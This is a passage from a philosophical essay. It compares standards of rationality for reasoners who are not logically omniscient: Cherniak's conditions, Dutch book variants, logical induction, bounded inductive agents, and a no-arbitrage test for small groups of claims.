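| 100 | 10 microseconds | 3,200 years | 1 microsecond |
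| 500 | A quarter of a millisecond | 31 billion years | 13 days |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 32 trillion years | 40 trillion years |

The method in the third column runs in polynomial time, unlike the one in the last column. But the last method is faster until questions are nearly 1,000 symbols long, and at that length both would take more than 30 trillion years.

Computer scientists answer that exponents like 10 are rare, and that once someone finds a polynomial method for a natural problem, others usually improve it. This is a fair reply, but the improved method can still be impractical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts testing whether a number is prime as feasible, because a method published in 2004 does it in polynomial time. In a later version by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance, the time grows roughly as the sixth power of the number's length in binary digits. A number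 with 400 decimal digits has about 1,330 binary digits, and 1,330<sup>6</sup> steps would take some 175 years at a billion steps a second. In practice, computers use randomized tests, which take a fraction of a second and have a tiny chance of error.

Formulas for how running times grow can mislead even more badly about questions of a particular size. Pantsar says in *Descriptive complexity, computational tractability, and the logical and cognitive foundations of mathematics* that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes roughly *n*² steps and that factoring an *n*-digit number takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. At 250 digits, these formulas give 62,500 steps for multiplying and about 80 for factoring. Factoring a 250-digit number in 2020 took the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work on a single processor core, spread over many machines. The factoring formula is only a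 rough guide to growth, and what it leaves out makes an enormous difference at 250 digits.

Pantsar criticizes the "P-cognition thesis", which holds that only functions computable in polynomial time can model human mental abilities. He argues that complexity classes are too coarse for this purpose because they don't reflect the methods people actually use, such as drawing diagrams, or the limited size of the questions people face. At a fixed size, a problem that takes exponential time in general can be easier than one that takes polynomial time. Pantsar would keep the thesis as a rough guideline for building models, but not as a strict limit.

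Complexity theorists also rate a method by its slowest case at each problem size. This is misleading for the simplex method, which businesses use to plan production and transport. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponentially many steps, but it is fast on nearly all the problems that people actually give it. The worst case matters to someone designing Levesque and Brachman's robot, who needs a guarantee. But when we ask whether a woman should have noticed a particular consequence of her beliefs, it matters only how hard that consequence was to find.

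Polynomial time is hard to apply to a single inference, because complexity theory classifies problems that consist of infinitely many questions. A single yes-or-no question always has a fast program that answers it correctly. For example, if the question is whether the axioms imply Goldbach's conjecture, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. To call the question hard, we have to treat it as one of a family, and the classification then depends on which family we choose and how we measure the size of its members.

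The woman's question about the 87,653rd digit of π, for example, is an instance of "what is the *n*th digit of π?" The best known methods for answering it take time that grows a little faster than *n*, which is polynomial in *n*. But the Stanford Encyclopedia follows the usual convention of measuring a number by the length of its numeral, and 87,653 has only five digits. Each extra digit makes the calculation take about ten times as long, so by this measure the time is exponential.

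### Changing the limit on traders

Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's running time to be polynomial in the number of the day. But a polynomial bound also allows any fixed number of extra steps. A trader could complete Cherniak's truth table for 138 beliefs each day and still be efficiently computable, because the table always has the same 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows. Cherniak chose this calculation because nothing in the universe could finish it, yet it counts as feasible for a trader.

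This is less damaging to logical induction than it would be to a theory of human reasoning, because Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim that polynomial time is the limit of what anyone can do. Their construction would also work for traders limited to *n*² steps on day *n*, though the resulting reasoner would be weaker.

Allowing traders more computing time would force the reasoner to set more accurate prices. Suppose the *n*th sentence is that the digit of π in position 2<sup>*n*</sup> is a 7, so the sentence for day 30 is about a digit more than a billion places along. If this list is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1, as Garrabrant and colleagues assume for the Ackermann positions, a logical inductor's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* will approach 10 cents. A trader with exponential time could calculate the digit on day *n*, then buy the sentence if it was true and sell it if it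 was false. The reasoner could avoid being exploited by this trader only if her prices approached a dollar for the true sentences and zero for the false ones.

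## Whether safety from bounded traders makes a reasoner rational

The logical induction criterion gets harder to pass as the traders get more computing time. So anyone who treats passing it as a mark of rationality has to explain why these traders count and stronger or weaker ones don't, and what a trader's winnings have to do with rationality. Philosophers had been arguing about which bettors to count for almost fifty years before Garrabrant and colleagues set their limit on computing time.

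### A bettor who knows no more than you do

In the usual Dutch book argument, the bettor has no inside information about the world but may use unlimited logic. Versions of the argument differ over which truths must have probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* requires this only of the tautologies of propositional logic, but notes that other versions require it of all logical truths, or even all necessary truths.

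In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking objected that even the logical part asks too much. Someone offered a bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He proposed a weaker test, which Ellery Eells describes and criticizes in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990).

Hacking treats ignorance of logic like ignorance of fact, so the bettor may know only what his opponent knows. In Hacking's strict sense of "know", a person can know A, know that A implies B and know that such inferences are valid, and still not know B because she hasn't put them together. She fails the test if someone who knows nothing she doesn't know could tell that certain bets, each fair by her credences, would together lose her money. To pass, she must give probability 1 to the sentences she knows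 to be true, and when she knows that A and B can't both be true, her credence in "A or B" must be the sum of her credences in each.

The man who gave a sentence 0.5 and its negation 0.6 fails, provided he knows that exactly one of them is true. The woman who gave Goldbach's conjecture 0.7 and the three-primes claim 0.5 passes until she notices that the conjecture implies the claim. Her credence of 0.1 that the digit of π is a 7 also passes. The man with a computer can't bet against her, because he knows the digit and she doesn't.

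*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a reason for limiting the bettor in this way. A Dutch book guarantees a loss "whatever happens", and Pettigrew takes that phrase to cover every possibility that the person hasn't yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other kind of thinking. If it covered only what actually happens, everyone who made an unlucky choice would be irrational. If it covered only what could really have happened, people would be irrational for lacking evidence. For example, the American activist Stokely Carmichael took the name Kwame Ture, and nobody can be a different person from himself, so a bettor could make a Dutch book against anyone who hadn't heard that they were the same man. It seems wrong to call that person irrational, because she lacks the evidence to rule out their being two people. Pettigrew thinks the same about someone who hasn't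 reasoned long enough to rule out a logical impossibility.

De Finetti proved that credences are then safe exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the possibilities that remain. Before the woman notices the implication, four possibilities remain for her. Her credences are such an average, with a weight of 0.5 on both claims being true, 0.2 on only Goldbach's conjecture being true and 0.3 on neither being true. Noticing the implication rules out the possibility that only the conjecture is true. In the other three, the three-primes claim is true whenever the conjecture is, so no weights can make the conjecture more probable than the claim.

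### Why the limit can't be the reasoner's own ignorance

Eells thinks this test is much too weak. If the bettor knows no more than the woman does, he can't see any inconsistency that she has missed. The test requires only that she not know she is incoherent, and it becomes easier to pass the less she thinks about how her beliefs connect. Kelly passes because she never put her two beliefs about the grizzly cub together.

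Dogramaci had a related worry that a rule of this kind is empty because, for any claim, somebody might not know enough to rule out its being false. Pettigrew replies that the rule still binds each particular person. He has derived one textbook tautology many times while teaching logic, so he must be certain of it, and he would break the rule if some lapse left him only 0.5 confident of it. This answers Dogramaci but not the complaint that a lazier thinker has fewer rules to obey. For that, Pettigrew relies on a separate account of when ignorance of logic deserves criticism, based on Good's theorem about the value of information. On this account, the lazy thinker's fault is that she didn't think when thinking was worth it, and the argument for this doesn't involve the bettor.

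Eells also rejects a stricter proposal, which Daniel Garber made in 1983 to solve a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had long known of a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't explain, and physicists counted it in favour of Einstein's theory when he proposed it. But someone who is already certain of the drift can't become more confident in the theory by learning about the drift. Garber answered that the physicists had instead learned that the theory implied the drift. They could learn this only if they weren't already logically omniscient. He therefore required certainty only about the tautologies of propositional logic and treated every other sentence as a unit without internal structure.

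On Garber's rule, a person has to be certain of a tautology a thousand pages long but may doubt that every fox is a fox, because the word "every" puts that sentence outside propositional logic. A richer logic would have the same problem, since it too would contain enormously complex truths and leave out some very simple ones. Eells concluded that the line between the logical facts a rational person must see and those she may miss should depend on their complexity. Alternatively, rationality could come in degrees, according to where the line falls for each person. He left it to others to define the measure.

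Garrabrant and colleagues cite both philosophers as calling for a weaker Dutch book condition. Their own version limits the time a program may take to write out the bets.

| Test | Who may bet | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| The original Dutch book | Anyone, with all of logic | One set of bets that is certain to lose |
| Hacking's | Someone who knows only what the reasoner knows | One set of bets that this person can tell is certain to lose |
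| Logical induction | Any trading rule that a program can carry out in polynomial time | Possible winnings that grow without limit while possible losses stay limited |

Replacing Hacking's bettor with bounded traders answers the objection to his test, because a reasoner can't weaken the traders by refusing to think. But it doesn't settle which logical facts a person must see, as Eells wanted, because the logical induction criterion doesn't require a reasoner to have seen any particular fact by any particular day. Kelly passes both Hacking's test, which applies to her credences today but only to connections she has noticed, and the logical induction criterion, which covers connections she hasn't noticed but only in the long run.

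### How much one condition explains

The best argument for the criterion is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues derive ten properties from it that people had proposed for quite different reasons. Gaifman wanted a reasoner's final beliefs to be coherent. Savage was worried about digits of π. Carnap was an early source of the idea that nobody should be completely certain of a claim without a proof, and Hintikka proposed that someone who knows a thing also knows that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this argument with the case for ordinary probability theory, which rests partly on the many good properties that follow from immunity to Dutch books. They claim only that their criterion captures "a portion of" good reasoning about logical facts.

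The proofs show that a reasoner whom no e.c. trader exploits has the ten properties. This is some reason to think well of her, since a condition unrelated to good reasoning would be unlikely to imply all ten. But the proofs don't show that every reasoner whom some trader exploits is at fault. The woman who never adds up her forty daily prices is exploitable, but on the cost-based view she may be right not to bother when the sum isn't worth her time. Her exploitability would show that she is irrational only if the bets themselves revealed a fault in her.

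### What a loss to a trader reveals

Few people will ever meet a bettor who wants to trade on their opinions about number theory, so it isn't obvious why they should care how much such a bettor could win. For ordinary Dutch books, Ramsey answered that an incoherent person's choices depend on how the options are described. The man with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 values two shares at $1.10 in total, though he can see that together they must pay exactly $1. He has made a mistake even if nobody ever sells him the shares.

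The answer needs adjusting for logical induction, because the reasoner often can't see what her shares are worth. A trader that exploits her is a program that uses some pattern in the truths, and its unlimited winnings show that she never stops neglecting that pattern. It doesn't matter that no real traders exist, because in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm the reasoner simulates the traders herself to find out which patterns to trust. But imagining a trader who profits from a pattern doesn't settle whether she is at fault for neglecting it when it isn't worth her time.

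Another objection is that losing money is a practical misfortune, while the question was whether her beliefs are any good. There is a strong reply for credences held at a single time, because Pettigrew derives the same rule from accuracy for a wide family of accuracy measures, including the sum of squared differences used earlier. Once the woman has ruled out the case where Goldbach's conjecture is true and the three-primes claim is false, credences of 0.6 in both are more accurate by that measure than her 0.7 and 0.5 in every remaining case.

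| What is true | Inaccuracy of 0.7 and 0.5 | Inaccuracy of 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Only the three-primes claim | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Neither claim | 0.74 | 0.72 |

That result doesn't automatically carry over to logical induction, which is a condition on an infinite series of credences. The practical reading fits logical induction badly anyway. The trader that buys an unsettled sentence as its price sinks towards zero exploits the reasoner even if the sentence is false, in which case she never pays out and keeps whatever the trader spent. Her fault is that she came too close to certainty without a proof, and the money is only a measure of that fault.

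### Refusing to bet

Dutch book arguments need a premise connecting belief to betting. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, introduces it as the assumption that a person's credences match her betting prices. In Pettigrew's version, someone who is 70% confident of rain must be willing to pay any price under $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains. A cautious person would often rather not, and she might also take the offer as evidence about the outcome, since someone eager to bet on the 87,653rd digit of π has probably looked it up.

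Logical induction handles suspicious offers quite well. The algorithm takes the traders' strategies into account before it sets the day's prices, so an offer can change what the reasoner believes. But the reasoner can't refuse to trade. She must buy and sell at the same price, and any sentence she hasn't priced is given a price of 0, so traders can buy it for nothing. This is harsh on someone who has never thought about a sentence, because it treats her as certain that the sentence is false.

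The statistician Peter Walley developed a gentler alternative in 1991, with one price for buying and a higher one for selling. Suppose the woman would buy Goldbach shares at up to 40 cents and sell them at 90 cents or more, and her limits for the three-primes claim are 30 and 80 cents. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, because coherent credences, such as 0.5 for Goldbach and 0.6 for the three-primes claim, lie within her limits. But someone who buys only at $0 and sells only at $1 is also safe, and we learn nothing about her beliefs from her prices. If reasoners may decline bets, safety from bettors can't be enough for rationality, because having no opinions is the safest policy. The criterion needs either its harsh rule against declining bets or a separate reason to form a view.

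### Finite losses and smooth traders

A reasoner may lose any finite amount and still pass the logical induction criterion. A partial defense of this is that she has to learn which patterns to trust, and nobody can learn that without making mistakes. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) go further. They think no theory can tell a bounded reasoner at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture today, so we have to settle for one on which she learns to do well.

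Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does somewhat better than the criterion requires. The combined trader never wins more than $1 and its parts together never lose more than $2, so no part can win more than $3. Undoing the scaling gives a limit on what trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars can win after the algorithm starts to simulate it, which is 3 × 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars. With a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304 for the tenth trader and about 10<sup>32</sup> dollars for the hundredth.

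The limits are finite, but much tighter for traders near the top of the list. Whoever writes the list chooses the order, and therefore which patterns the reasoner learns quickly. Carr's question about which limitations to forgive then becomes a question about which patterns to put first, and the criterion doesn't answer it.

For ordinary sentences, the continuity rule restricts traders only slightly. It also looks like a way of excluding the people who would win, because it bans switching abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, which real bettors can do. But a continuous trader can buy a whole share at any price up to 49.9 cents and then taper off to nothing at 50, so it differs from the banned trader only at prices within a tenth of a cent of 50.

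The difference is large for the sentence that says its own price is below 50 cents, since the banned trader would win about 50 cents a day or more. Smithies thinks a standard can apply to people who can't meet it, but no possible price is right for this sentence, so even his perfect reasoner would fail. Losing to the banned trader therefore isn't evidence of bad reasoning. The continuity rule seems justified by the need for a test that somebody could pass.

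### Testing hypotheses instead of facing traders

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the traders with rival pieces of advice. Each day an agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate of the reward. A *hypothesis* does the same two things, recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent considers all the hypotheses that some program can compute within a chosen time limit. (They also call these "efficiently computable", but the limit needn't be polynomial.)

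An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not on average higher than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis must have failed. To measure failure, add up the actual reward minus the promised reward over all the tests. On the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this total must sink below every limit.

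No single test can lower the total by more than 1, so the agent can't permanently reject a hypothesis after a few bad results and has to keep testing.

Suppose that each day the agent can take either a sure payment or a bet that pays 1 if a particular binary digit far into π is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sure payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody with the agent's resources can predict the digits better than chance.

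| Hypothesis | Average result of each test | May the agent reject it forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment, and promise exactly that | 0 | No |
| Take the bet, and promise 0.49 | +0.01 | No |
| Take the bet, and promise 0.7 | −0.2 | Yes, if it keeps testing |

Since the agent can't keep rejecting the first two, its estimate must eventually be at least 0.6 on the good days and at least 0.49 on the others. The same reasoning applies to promises of 0.499 and so on, which raises the second figure to 0.5. The first condition then requires the agent to earn what it estimates, an average of 0.55 a day. It can do this only by taking the sure payment on nearly all the good days and the bet on nearly all the others.

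Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding a daily auction among the hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it earns runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks from day to day but adds up without limit, so even one that has failed can eventually afford to bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and they show that, except in trivial cases, it can't run in the same amount. The logical induction algorithm, by contrast, is impractically slow.

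If an efficient program can always pick out an option that guarantees some amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount (Theorem 3). Since an agent can usually refuse to bet, this protects it from Dutch books, but only on average. An agent that lost a dollar on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would lose an unlimited amount in total, while its average daily loss shrank to zero. In this respect the condition is weaker than the logical induction criterion. The agent also learns to value unpredictable options at their average payoff (Theorem 4).

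The theory has a clear advantage when the environment depends on what the agent does. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knew it would take the first option would know that the second was worth 1, and so would take the second. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this contradiction by not defining rewards for options the agent doesn't take. Following advice to take the first option always yields the promised 0.5, so the agent learns to follow it. The theory doesn't require a continuity rule or an agent that chooses at random.

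Other agents are also part of the environment. Two of these agents repeatedly playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game of cooperation and betrayal that Levine's two programs faced, can learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round. But the conditions don't favour cooperation, because Theorem 5 covers nearly every outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves, including outcomes barely better than mutual betrayal.

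This approach removes some of the objections to traders. The agent actually receives the rewards, and it can't decline to play because it has to pick an option. But the two conditions still don't account for the time and effort that thinking takes. If a hypothesis adds up the woman's forty prices and recommends the better option, that option always yields the promised reward, so the conditions require her to learn to do as well on average, however little time she has.

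Testing can also be dangerous, which the theory leaves out. Oesterheld and colleagues consider agents that aim at the best reward in the present decision, regardless of its consequences for later ones. Someone whose choices can kill her shouldn't test infinitely often a hypothesis that recommends eating an unknown mushroom and promises a delicious meal. She would need a reason to reject it untested, and the second condition doesn't allow her one. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether stronger conditions could make an agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit.

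### Bettors who look at a few claims at a time

Another way to limit a trader is to restrict how many claims he can combine. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint from September, considers traders who bet on at most *k* logically related claims at a time, within a fixed total stake. The reasoner fails if such a trader can make a guaranteed profit today, so the test doesn't depend on long-run performance.

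Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each work either the day shift or the night shift, and a manager is 90% confident of each of these claims:

- Ann and Bob work different shifts.
- Bob and Cal work different shifts.
- Ann and Cal work different shifts.

Any two of the claims can both be true, so a credence of 0.9 in each is coherent, and a trader who looks at only two claims at a time can't make a sure profit. But there are only two shifts, so the three claims can't all be true. A trader who looks at all three can sell the manager a share in each for a total of $2.70 and pay back at most $2. That guarantees a profit of 70 cents, or about 23 cents a share. The manager has to lower each credence by the same amount, from 0.9 to about 0.67, to become coherent.

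In general, Dragonevskiy shows that the largest profit per share a trader with limit *k* can guarantee equals the distance between the reasoner's credences and coherent ones, measured on the permitted group of at most *k* claims where that distance is greatest (Theorem 5). So the reasoner is safe from all these traders exactly when her credences are coherent within each permitted group, even if they aren't coherent overall. Most of the mathematics is older, as the preprint makes clear.

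For a fixed *k*, checking this takes polynomial time. Cherniak's 138 beliefs contain 438,127 groups of three or fewer, and each group has at most eight combinations of truth values, so a computer could check them all in moments. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would show that P equals NP. The test therefore gives a graded standard. A person can be coherent up to groups of two, or three, or ten, and each step up takes more work to check.

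This comes closer than logical induction to what Eells wanted, because it gives degrees of rationality that don't depend on what the reasoner has noticed. But the size of a group is only a rough guide to how hard it is to check. A single sentence can be a tautology a thousand pages long, and it may be hard to determine whether three complicated sentences can all be true. Dragonevskiy avoids this by admitting only groups that fit a chosen list of inference rules, such as "if A then B, and A, so B". The standard then depends on the list, much as Garber's depended on his choice of logic.

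If a person's credences fail at some level, moving them to the nearest credences that pass also makes them more accurate in every possible case, by the squared measure used above. This extends Staffel's point about the benefits of becoming less incoherent, because it applies to each level separately, so a person can gain from passing a low level without passing the highest one.

Dragonevskiy also applied the test to four small language models. Within one question format, their typical guaranteed loss was under 3 cents per dollar staked, but a trader who compared their answers to the same question in two formats could make an average sure profit of 2 to 15 cents per dollar. Dragonevskiy attributes part of the larger models' apparent coherence to their near-total confidence in almost everything. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

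Coherence within small groups of claims doesn't require much knowledge. In Dragonevskiy's words, "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books". Similarly, if someone puts 0.91 on the digit of π being a 9 and 0.01 on each of the others, no trader who relies only on the logical relations among the ten claims can exploit her, whatever *k* is. Only a bettor who learns how such bets turn out can profit from her mistake, and for remote digits he needs many bets.

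## The standards applied to the same reasoners

Cherniak starts from the fact that nobody can draw every consequence of what they believe, and so do Garrabrant and colleagues. But neither *Logical Induction* nor the shorter account they published in 2017 cites Cherniak. The nearest links are Aaronson and Herbert Simon, both of whom Garrabrant and colleagues cite. Aaronson thought Cherniak's work was close in spirit to his own, and Cherniak also cites Simon.

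One way to compare the standards is to apply them all to the same four people. Cherniak gave verdicts on someone undecided about Goldbach's conjecture and on someone who forgets an obvious step. Garrabrant and colleagues proved the theorem that settles the case of a reasoner with a long spell of nonsense. The other verdicts, and the comparisons between the standards, come from applying the definitions and not from these sources.

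A logical inductor has prices but no desires, so none of its inferences are useful or useless in Cherniak's sense. Cherniak's believer has a set of sentences without probabilities, and she adds a sentence to it when she makes an inference. To apply both standards to the same people, suppose that each person below has ordinary desires, acts on her prices, and counts as believing a sentence when she prices it at 90 cents or more.

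| Reasoner | Full coherence | Cherniak's minimal condition | Cherniak's normative condition | Costs and stakes | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her prices are nonsense for 10<sup>100</sup> days, then match a logical inductor's | Fails | Has no beliefs during the nonsense | Does not apply until she has beliefs | Fails, if a little thought would have helped | Passes |
| She prices a list of useless theorems at 0 for ever | Fails | Has beliefs | Passes | Passes | Fails |
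| She is undecided about Goldbach's conjecture | Fails if the axioms settle it | Has beliefs | Passes | Passes, if she has given it the time it deserves | Passes, unless the axioms settle it and she never changes her mind |
| He forgets one obvious, useful step | Fails | Has beliefs | Fails | Usually fails | Passes |

### A very long run of nonsense

Suppose a woman sets her prices at random for 10<sup>100</sup> days, except that she always prices both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation at 90 cents. After that, her prices are those of some logical inductor. (The universe is about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> days old.)

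Each day, a trader who sells her one share of each of the two sentences takes in $1.80 and owes $1. By the end of the nonsense, the trader has made 8 × 10<sup>99</sup> dollars. Because that sum is finite, the trader hasn't exploited her.

No other efficient trader can exploit her either, because none can exploit the original inductor. A trader that exploited her would have to win unlimited amounts after the nonsense ended, and it could make the same trades against the original inductor. Its formulas might refer to her old prices, but it could store those in a fixed list. The list would be very long, but it would never grow, so the trader would still count as efficient.

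By the minimal condition, she has no beliefs during the nonsense. If she prices "it is raining" and "if it rains, the dam will break" at 99 cents today, we can't infer anything about her price for "the dam will break" or about whether she will leave the valley. Over 10<sup>100</sup> days, random prices will often look like good inferences, but Cherniak's requirement of negative rationality excludes them.

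Working out that the dam will break is useful to her only while she still has time to leave. So although Cherniak's condition concerns what a believer *would* infer and sets no deadline, she doesn't meet it just by making useful inferences eventually. Cherniak also wants beliefs to help us predict what people do, and hers would not help anyone predict her actions within their own lifetime.

A reasoner can fail the standard of coherence even after her prices stop being nonsense. If she prices only finitely many sentences each day, and the rest count as 0, then every day infinitely many theorems have a price of 0, although coherence requires a price of 1. A logical inductor of this kind becomes coherent in the limit but is not coherent on any particular day.

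### Theorems that nobody needs

In a sequence of sentences, the *n*th joins *n* + 1 copies of "1 + 1 = 2" with "and", so the first is "1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 2". A program can write out the *n*th sentence in time roughly proportional to *n*. A sensible woman knows that 1 + 1 = 2 but never thinks about any of these longer sentences. Under the rule that unlisted sentences count as 0, she always assigns 0 to all of them.

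Cherniak's "heuristic imbecile" does nothing but produce conjunctions like these. A reasoner who ignores them can easily meet the minimal condition. She can also meet the normative condition, which requires her to ignore them because it calls for "all (and only)" the feasible inferences that look useful.

But a trader that buys one share of the *n*th sentence on day *n* exploits her. It pays nothing for the shares, so its net worth never falls below zero. Once the deductive process has listed "1 + 1 = 2", every open world makes all the conjunctions true, and the trader's net worth on day *n* is *n* dollars. The trader doesn't prove anything or need to know that the sentences are true. To stop it, she would have to write the sentences down, and in her first thousand days she would write "1 + 1 = 2" about half a million times.

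Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion doesn't require us to say that she gives these sentences a probability of 0, when she would agree to any of them on hearing it. The criterion applies to any program that computes a price for every sentence, whether or not anyone has written the price down. If we use the price she would give when asked, this particular trader makes almost nothing.

The problem returns with a different list. Let the *n*th sentence state the correct product of two *n*-digit numbers, for which she has just as little use. When asked for a price, she says 50 cents, because she can't be bothered to check. A trader can buy one of these sentences, wait for its proof, and buy another, gaining 50 cents each time. Pricing every such claim at $1 wouldn't help, since another trader would then sell her false claims. She has to tell the true claims from the false ones, which by the school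 method, at one single-digit multiplication a second, would take her more than 24 hours a day from day 294 onwards.

The cost-based theories lead to Cherniak's conclusion here, since she gains nothing by checking. But if the traders were real, the theorems would be useful, because she would be losing a dollar a day on the conjunctions. Under both the normative condition and the cost-based theories, she should then spend a few seconds preventing the loss. So the disagreement about her depends on the traders being imaginary.

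### An open conjecture

A mathematician accepts the axioms of arithmetic, wants to know whether they imply Goldbach's conjecture, and prices a bet on it at 70 cents. Cherniak says that people like her accept the axioms even without knowing whether the conjecture follows, so she meets the minimal condition. She also meets the normative condition, because working out the answer would be useful to her but isn't feasible. This holds whether the axioms prove the conjecture, refute it or do neither.

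Whether she is fully coherent depends on whether the axioms settle the conjecture. Her 70 cents is incoherent if they settle it either way but may be coherent if they don't, so nobody can currently say whether she meets this standard.

Logical induction allows her any price today. Its long-run requirements depend on the axioms, as those of coherence do. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing the deductive process as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. If a proof of the conjecture enters the database and she stays at 70 cents for ever, a trader can exploit her by buying a share every day at a sure profit of 30 cents. If the axioms don't settle the conjecture, she is allowed to stay at 70 cents for ever.

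Cherniak and logical induction both allow a reasoner to be undecided about a conjecture, but for different reasons. Cherniak excuses her because the inference is too hard for her, so she loses that excuse once she reads a one-page proof she can follow. Under logical induction, she could read the proof, agree with every line, and still assign the conjecture a probability of 0.7 a thousand years later.

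She may also learn something that supports a claim without proving it. Garrabrant and colleagues begin with an example. In work published in 2014, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Zhang's result tempted Garrabrant and colleagues to become more confident of the conjecture, but it was unclear how much more. His theorem doesn't imply the conjecture, so Cherniak's conditions don't require anyone to deduce one from the other. Logical induction does address changes in confidence of this kind, although its theorems don't determine how large this one should be.

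The cost-based theories instead address how long she should work on the conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues use Goldbach's conjecture to illustrate that a logical inductor has no way to answer this. They see "no obvious mechanism" for making it concentrate on sentences that could imply or refute the conjecture. They imagine a separate program that chooses what to work on and consults a partly trained inductor about which other facts are likely to be related. Sometimes the program would choose to train the inductor further. They call these ideas "purely speculative". Like Levine's cooperating programs, this one would have to act without information about whether the inductor's prices had become reliable.

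### One forgotten step

A man believes that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and he believes that he is playing it. He wants to stay on good terms with the landlord, but he hasn't thought about the landlord since he picked up the trumpet. Both beliefs come from an example in Cherniak, who says that someone with both in mind at once would have to be a very odd case not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. It is much more ordinary to forget one of the beliefs.

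He still has both beliefs, since a single lapse doesn't violate the minimal condition. But he violates the normative condition, because the inference was sound, easy and useful to him.

Logical induction can cover this case too. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences it prices needn't be about mathematics. They could describe the bits of a webcam image, with a deductive process that reports what the camera sees. Suppose the man prices "I am playing the trumpet" at 95 cents, "if I am playing the trumpet, the landlord will be angry" at 95 cents, and "the landlord will be angry" at 10 cents. A trader sells him one share in each of the first two sentences and buys one share in the last, taking in $1.80. If the landlord will be angry, the trader owes at most $2 and its own share pays $1. If he won't be, the first two sentences can't both be true, so the trader owes at most $1.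 Either way it makes at least 80 cents.

If he never repeats the mistake, that is all the trader wins. If he repeats it once a year forever, the trader's winnings have no limit and it exploits him. The same is true if the gap between mistakes keeps doubling.

Logical induction is therefore more lenient about a single lapse than Cherniak's normative condition, but much stricter about a habit of lapses than his minimal condition. On Cherniak's account, a man who forgot something obvious every year forever could still have beliefs, provided that he made enough other inferences. The theories that weigh the effort of reasoning may excuse the habit too, because a memory that never lost a connection might take so much effort to maintain that angering a landlord once a year would be preferable.

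### Whose limits count

In his chart of the conditions, Cherniak describes the inferences that the normative condition requires as feasible "for A", where A is the person we are judging. If A is a child, or exhausted, fewer inferences are feasible and the condition requires less. Logical induction instead puts its limit on the traders, and a child would face the same traders as a great mathematician. Giving the traders more time makes the standard harder for both to meet, but it doesn't change which inferences are feasible for either.

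A reasoner in the finitary predicament can therefore be exploited even if she lives for ever. Suppose she can do only a million steps of calculation a day, and her prices depend on those steps alone. By day *n* she has done *n* million steps, and an efficient trader has time to repeat them all. It can work out her price for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" before trading, and always take the winning side. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it gains at least 50 cents a time and never risks more than 50 cents, so it exploits her.

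It follows that a creature with a fixed daily capacity, such as a human, could not meet the logical induction criterion if it lived forever. If it dies, nothing it ever believed can violate the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by giving their reasoner more computing power each day. The reasoner is "deductively limited" because there are always proofs it hasn't found, but its limits expand over time. In that respect, a logical inductor resembles the Turing machines that Cherniak contrasted with people.

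The two theories also mean different things by a feasible task. For Cherniak, the task is inferring a conclusion from some beliefs, while a trader in logical induction only has to write out sentences and orders. Logical induction can therefore require confidence in claims that the reasoner couldn't derive. For example, Hardy could reasonably trust Ramanujan's next formula even if its proof was far beyond him. Cherniak's normative condition wouldn't require Hardy to believe the formula, because he couldn't feasibly infer it from what he knew. Cherniak's conditions concern deduction, and he deliberately leaves aside whether a believer also needs some ability to learn from past cases.

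### Deadlines and degrees

In Cherniak's theory, deadlines come from what people want, though neither theory sets any itself. Cherniak remarks that choosing questions more carefully stops being worthwhile when a person could do other things that will help only if she does them now. If she needs a conclusion by six o'clock, it is no longer useful after that.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors learn "in a timely manner", but this sets no deadline. The phrase covers only the days after some starting day, which can come arbitrarily late, so a reasoner who spends 10<sup>100</sup> days on nonsense can still learn in a timely manner.

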